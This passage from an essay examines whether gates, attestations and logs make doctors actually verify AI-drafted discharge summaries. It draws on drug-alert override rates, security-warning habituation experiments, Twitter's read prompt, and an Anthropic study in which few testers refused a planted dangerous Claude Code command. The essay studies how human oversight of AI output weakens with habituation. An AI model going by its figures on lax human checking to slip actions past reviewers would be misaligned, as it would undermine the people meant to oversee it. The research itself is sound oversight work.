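Suppose the hospital adds a gate and a box that reads "I have verified this summary". The doctor clicks through the links, ticks the box and signs, and the false stenosis claim later harms the patient. The hospital and the software company can now produce a record that she opened the source and vouched for the text. On this view, the control has protected the hospital and the company but not the patient or the doctor.

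The objection is strongest when the doctor couldn't realistically do what she attests to. The clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study took about 2.4 minutes to judge each statement, and at that pace 20 claims would take her 48 minutes. According to Stanford, writing a discharge summary takes only 15 to 30 minutes, so checking every claim that thoroughly would take more time than the draft saved. She could go faster because she knows the patient and has links. But a hospital that introduces drafts to save time, then asks her to attest that she checked everything, is encouraging her to sign something untrue.

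A log can also lead people to blame the wrong person. In the earlier example of 100 doctors behind a gate, all 100 opened the source but only 24 read it. The log would make it look as though the other 76 had checked too. If the gate were optional, a doctor who had read the scan that morning and saw no need to reopen it would look less careful than a colleague who opened it without reading it.

Doctors already carry much of the risk. A commentary from The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, warns that they risk their livelihoods on the AI being accurate each time they click "OK" without checking thoroughly. But liability doesn't make everyone check. The later decisions show that some lawyers still didn't read their cases after *Mata*, despite the threat of a fine. These lawyers may be a small minority, and *Mata* may have frightened most others into checking.

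But without logs, nobody would know if checking had stopped. Stanford could use them to see how many ChatEHR users go back to the patient's record after reading a summary, and NYU could see whether anyone opens its new links. Logs could also protect a careful doctor, who would otherwise have only her word as evidence that she had looked at the scan.

The reply's success depends on how the hospital uses the log. If three of 100 doctors routinely sign summaries within ten seconds, the hospital can talk to those three. If 95 do, the cause is the workload or the interface, and disciplining the one doctor whose patient was harmed would punish her for doing what nearly everyone does.

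The wording of the attestation also matters. A doctor who signs "I compared the valve finding with the scan report" is attesting to a check that takes a few seconds, and a log can show whether she opened the report. Signing "I have verified this summary" truthfully would take nearly an hour's work that nobody expects her to do. If a hospital requires the second statement and its own log shows doctors signing in ten seconds, it will also find it hard to argue, if a patient sues, that it believed the summaries had been verified.

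## What alerts, warnings and share prompts show about repeated gates

If the doctor signs five summaries a day, she will face an evidence gate about a thousand times a year. Most of the experiments that required a step before accepting an AI claim lasted one session, so they can't show how she would treat the gate after a year. Hospitals and software companies have much longer experience with prescribing alerts, security warnings and prompts to read before sharing.

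Habituation is the decline in a person's response to a signal that keeps repeating. It is a simple form of learning and doesn't involve a decision. Unlike a doctor who decides to skip a check because she expects to find nothing, a doctor who has habituated to a warning clicks through it before she has thought about it, and she may do the same when the warning matters.

### How often doctors override prescribing alerts

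Prescribing software warns doctors about possible problems with an order, such as two drugs that interact badly. Doctors can usually dismiss, or "override", these alerts, and they nearly always do. In two Saudi hospitals, they overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts between 2015 and 2017, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a rate of 92.2% for 7,098 interaction alerts at a hospital in Medina. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites a study in which doctors overrode 87.3% of alerts even in the highest severity class.

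Staff don't spend long on each alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a large health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or just under five seconds per alert.

Doctors can have a high override rate and still read the alerts. The most common reasons doctors in Medina gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. So in most cases they claimed to be following the advice in some other way, though some may just have picked the easiest option on the menu. But in a survey reported in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them.

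An evidence gate would probably produce more false alarms than these alerts do, because it appears whether or not the software suspects an error. If 2% of claims are wrong, 49 of every 50 gated claims will be correct. But the doctor can't dismiss a gate without opening the source. Override rates are therefore a better guide to second-source prompts and coloured marks, which she can ignore, than to gates.

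### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

The obvious remedy is to show fewer alerts. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that removing two types that physicians found tiresome, about 13,000 alerts a month, did not significantly change prescribing. The hospital seems to have lost little by dropping them. But the result doesn't show that physicians read the remaining alerts more carefully, which is the main benefit people hope for.

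*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, describes a large medical centre that was showing 48 alerts per admission and judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre cut the number of alerts by 75%, and acceptance improved. It would have improved even if nobody had paid any more attention to the alerts. Suppose doctors accept 10 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 75, of which they used to accept only two. They now accept 8 of the remaining 25, so the acceptance rate rises from 10% to 32% although they treat those 25 exactly as before.

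Better evidence comes from an alert, narrow from the start, that warns doctors when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports 2,361 of these alerts from 2020 to 2024. Doctors accepted between 60% and 66% of them every year, with no significant trend. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before, which suggests that they were considering the patient rather than clicking through automatically.

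So people can keep responding to a prompt for years if it is specific and usually worth reading. But the figures pool all the doctors, so new staff could hide a decline among those who had seen the alert many times. Much of the research on alerts is also weak. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), only two of 13 randomised trials concealed the upcoming group assignments from the people enrolling participants.

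### A drug alert that doctors couldn't click away

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger control in 2006 and 2007. Warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers' "nearly hard stop" blocked an order for the combination unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs. Clinicians had to call the pharmacy to certify this, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes the method as deliberately inconvenient.

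In a randomized trial, nearly 2,000 clinicians were assigned to either the hard stop or their hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians gave the desired response, which was to not reorder the drug within ten minutes, to 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% of the 148 in the control group.

The university's review board, which oversees research on patients, stopped the trial after about six months because two patients in the hard-stop group had received warfarin late and another two had received the antibiotic late. None of the four was harmed. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health website, reports that the longest delays were three days and attributes them to distracted prescribers. The board had originally rejected the trial because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

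Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of the 194 hard stops. At the control group's rate, they would have given it to about 26. The hard stop therefore changed about 85 orders and delayed four treatments, or one delay for every 21 orders changed. Whether the changes justify the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which the trial's main result doesn't measure.

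That result also counts some bad outcomes as good ones. Some patients, including some with HIV, need both drugs, and a clinician who gave up on a necessary order still counted as giving the "desired response". The four delayed treatments would probably have counted as successes too. Evaluating an AI gate by how many claims doctors delete would have the same flaw.

The trial provides little evidence about habituation. Nearly 2,000 clinicians received only 342 alerts between them, so most never saw one. The trial is good evidence that a rare and forceful interruption changes what people do, but a gate on every summary would be frequent, and after a few weeks it would no longer surprise people.

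A Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital provides evidence from heavier use. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 prescriptions that broke one of the hospital software's rules in 2024:

| What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a reminder) | 52,146 | 1.0% |
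| Revise it or write a reason (a warning) | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Revise it (a mandatory block) | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The difference between reminders and warnings is very large, and these doctors encountered the system all year. But the hospital chose how the system responded to each type of problem. It may have reserved blocks for clear mistakes that doctors were happy to fix, and used reminders where doctors had good reasons to disagree. Prescriptions with an inappropriate dose or frequency were stopped 67.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for those with an inappropriate indication (the wrong condition for the drug).

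One rule also accounted for 37% of the prescriptions the system stopped. In April 2024, pharmacists tightened the dosing rule for a nasal spray for children, and over the year doctors withdrew or changed 15,113 prescriptions that had the wrong dose of this spray. The monthly share of flagged prescriptions that were stopped peaked at 40.5% in May and fell to 32.7% by December. Doctors may have grown used to the alerts and heeded them less, or they may have learned the right dose and no longer triggered the alert they had been most willing to obey.

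### Making people handle the key text

Security researchers have tested something closer to an evidence gate, which makes people interact with a particular piece of text before they can go on. For *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues paid people to review online games. The third game seemed to need a software update, and 2,277 people saw a window where they could choose whether to install it. Some saw the publisher listed as "Microsoft", while others saw "Miicr0s0ft", a sign that the software might be malicious.

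In some versions, the install button worked only after people completed a step such as clicking "OK" on a note asking them to look at the publisher, dragging the mouse across the publisher's name, or retyping the name.

| Version of the window | Installed from "Microsoft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Difference | Installed the fake and couldn't identify its publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 61% | 2 points | 51% |
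| Click "OK" on a note | 68% | 55% | 14 points | 46% |
| Drag across the name | 56% | 36% | 20 points | 26% |
| Retype the name | 60% | 32% | 27 points | 8% |

People hardly distinguished the real publisher from the fake one when they saw the ordinary window. Making them retype the publisher's name cut installations from the fake publisher by almost half and barely affected installations from the real one. Making them drag across the name seemed to help too, but the difference from the ordinary window wasn't statistically significant.

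The last column shows that people can notice a warning sign and still not act on it. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake name and installed the software, 23 could later pick that name from a list. During piloting, some people who had recognised the odd name said they went ahead because they had antivirus software.

A separate experiment with 872 people tested the effect of repetition. Participants had five minutes to dismiss as many windows as they could. Each window had a line of text counting the windows dismissed so far, which they quickly learned to ignore. After about 22 windows in most versions, the line changed to "Press the No option below to finish this study early". With an ordinary window, 14% of people obeyed the first time they saw this. With bright highlighting, at most 20% did. Among people who had to wait or interact with the line, between 44% and 74% obeyed, and retyping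 was again the most effective.

Even so, about a quarter of the people who retyped the instruction didn't follow it. One participant carried on for fun, and others may have too, but people can also copy out a sentence without taking it in.

*Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, measured habituation itself by adding groups who saw few repetitions. With an ordinary window, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change by a factor of three. It also weakened some of the designs that only delayed people, but not the two that made people interact with the changed text.

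This is the best evidence that a forced step can keep working when it is repeated, and it suggests a better gate than one that only needs a click. The software could require the doctor to type the severity given in the scan report. It would only need to compare her typing with the passage on screen, so it wouldn't have to verify the draft. It would still need to find the right passage, because if it showed her the mistyped progress note, she would type "severe" and pass the check.

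These windows differ from AI text in other ways. Each had one short line that mattered, and the researchers knew which one it was, whereas a scan report may run to a page. The repetition also lasted only minutes, so a design that still works after 22 windows may not work after a thousand summaries.

People get faster with practice. The first drag took a median of 37 seconds, because people had to learn what to do, but the median soon fell below five. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues estimated that each drag adds three to four seconds even after practice. For 20 claims, that would be 60 to 80 seconds, a large part of the three minutes an AI draft saves at best.

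### Twitter's prompt to open the article

The largest trial of anything like open-before-accept was on Twitter, which in June 2020 began testing a prompt on Android phones for people about to share an article they hadn't opened. According to Search Engine Journal, the message began "Headlines don't tell the full story" and suggested reading the article first. The prompt was a nudge rather than a gate, because people could ignore it and share anyway (Ubergizmo, 2020).

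In September, Twitter announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that the number opening an article before sharing it rose by 33%. The announcement, reproduced by Neowin (2020), labels these results "More reading" and "More informed Tweeting", but both figures measure only whether people opened articles, not whether they read them.

The announcement gives relative increases without starting rates. If 30% of people used to open an article before sharing it, a 33% increase would bring that to 40%. If only 1% did, as with the sources in Google's AI Overviews, it would bring that to 1.3%. Twitter also didn't separate people's responses to their first prompt from their responses to later ones. A journalist for Consumer Reports wrote that the new prompt "shamed" her into going back and reading an article, but shame may be one of the first effects to fade as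 people see the prompt repeatedly.

No independent researchers seem to have tested Twitter's prompt. The closest research is *Are you sure?*, which reports three preregistered studies of a different message. After people chose to share a headline, a pop-up warned them that it could be fake. They were more likely to reconsider false headlines than true ones, but they reconsidered some true ones too. By contrast, Twitter's published results don't show whether the articles people decided not to share were any worse than the ones they shared.

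For AI text, the Twitter result mainly suggests that an optional prompt can increase clicks. A person sharing an article also has less at stake than a doctor signing a summary, and usually less reason to resent the interruption.

### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

AI agents that write and run code have introduced a new kind of gate, a permission request that users can see dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

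Most commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for what the testers thought was a general coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more requests.

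That drop looks like habituation, although tiredness would also produce it. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from the others, for example by working faster. The setting could bias the overall figure either way. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

Anthropic also had a reason to want a low figure, because it published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. Independent researchers should repeat the test, but 13.6% is so low that the true figure would be reassuring only if the bias were very large.

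Claude Code users approve almost every command but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans appear less often than commands and give users more information about what they will get. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught an error. Still, they evidently read some of what the tool shows them.

A permission request is easier to check than a claim in one respect, because the command is already on the screen. To check a claim, the doctor has to leave the draft, find the relevant line in the scan report and compare the two. If people miss a plainly dangerous command in front of them, a link that they open only to unlock a button is unlikely to work better.

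### Planting errors on purpose

Airport screeners have a similar problem. They look at X-rays of thousands of bags and almost never see a bomb, so they get little practice at finding one. Many airports use software that inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. The software tells the screener afterward that it was a test and whether she caught it. Supervisors can see what share of the planted items she catches.

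In laboratory experiments on visual search, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is a good reason to plant fake threats among the images screeners check, which makes targets less rare and gives screeners feedback. But it is hard to establish whether this helps screeners find real bombs, because there are too few real bombs to measure the effect. Screeners might also get good at spotting the software's stock of images without getting better at spotting anything else.

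A hospital could do the same with AI drafts. The software might change "moderate" to "severe" in one summary in 20, then tell the doctor whether she caught it and restore the correct word. She would get feedback on errors even if the drafts were nearly always right. The software could also remove an instruction, such as when to restart a blood thinner, to measure how often she notices omissions, which a log of opened sources can't do.

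The results would measure the hospital's overall catch rate more precisely than any one doctor's. A doctor with five summaries a day would meet a planted error every four working days. If she caught five of the first ten, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81% (a 95% confidence interval). If a hundred doctors together caught 500 of 1,000, the interval would be 47% to 53%.

Planting errors is riskier in a hospital than at an airport. A fictional gun exists only in an image, but another doctor may act on a summary that contains a planted diagnosis. The software therefore has to remove the diagnosis before anyone else can see the summary, even if the doctor checking it misses the error or the system crashes. A hospital that can't guarantee this should use practice drafts instead, although doctors may be more careful if they know they are practising. Planted errors also take time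 to find and correct, and a doctor might phone a colleague about a problem that doesn't exist.

Anthropic's experiment used one planted command, so it measured how alert people were but wasn't designed to make them more alert. Feedback after several such tests might have raised the 13.6%, and an AI company could test this cheaply.

### How often to interrupt, and for which claims

Suppose that the doctor catches errors at the rates the testers did. With a gate on all 20 claims, she is soon past 50 gates and catches 5% of the errors she opens. With gates on only four claims, she stays alert and catches 17%. For a draft with two errors:

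| Claims with a gate | Errors behind a gate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Four at random | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| Four that include both errors | 2 | 0.34 |

Showing fewer gates therefore isn't enough. Four gates on randomly chosen claims catch fewer errors than 20 gates, even if the doctor is more than three times as alert when she sees only four. Four gates are better only if their claims contain at least 29% of the errors, rather than the 20% expected from random choice, which choosing claims by risk could plausibly achieve. However, the rates come from a different task. Also, a doctor who signs five summaries a day would pass 50 gates within three days even with four per summary, unless her alertness recovers overnight.

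The gate's appearance and timing also matter. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) studied how habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings that resemble them. If a hospital made its evidence gate look like its drug alerts, doctors would already have learned to dismiss it. The security company Pindrop reports that Vance has also worked with Google engineers to find better times to show warnings, such as just after a video ends. Similarly, a gate should interrupt a doctor less if it appears after she has finished editing than while she is typing.

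Repeating a prompt that someone has postponed is a poor way to get their attention. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023) found that providers responded much more to interruptive alerts than to passive ones, but that postponing an alert saved them no time, partly because the alert reappeared. The paper suggests showing an alert at most two or three times per visit.

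### Letting people through in an emergency

Any gate strong enough to change behaviour will sometimes block the right action, so the doctor needs a way to override it. Everyone will use the override if it is too easy, but making it too hard will leave patients waiting, as happened in Strom's study.

The Shanghai hospital handled this with a time limit. When a doctor wrote a reason for keeping a prescription that had triggered a warning, an available pharmacist had 30 seconds to object, and otherwise the prescription went ahead. Tang and colleagues counted 1,384 prescriptions that went to a pharmacist. The time ran out on 295 of them, and 221 of those were issued. The limit avoids long delays, but it also lets prescriptions through without a second opinion when pharmacists are busiest.

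Strom's hospitals went back to a system in which ordering both drugs prompts a pharmacist to call the doctor. With the hard stop, a distracted doctor could walk away from a blocked order without anyone noticing. The important difference is that a pharmacist who has to make a call will notice that the order is still open.

A doctor could have a button that lets her sign an AI-written summary immediately and check it later. The next doctor would see which claims nobody had checked, and a named person would have a deadline for finishing the checks. This wouldn't suit actions that are hard to undo. Someone can correct a summary an hour later, but a lawyer can't take back a filed brief, and a patient may already have taken the dose given in a message.

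The hospital would also need to count how often people use the emergency override. ADL's *Read Article Prompt*, a design guide from an American civil rights organisation, recommends that platforms record how many people share anyway, how many read first and how many decide not to share. For summaries, the hospital would similarly count how many doctors use the override, how many open the evidence and sign without changes, and how many correct something. If doctors use the override for most summaries, the hospital probably has too many gates, and making the override harder to use would only bring back the delays.
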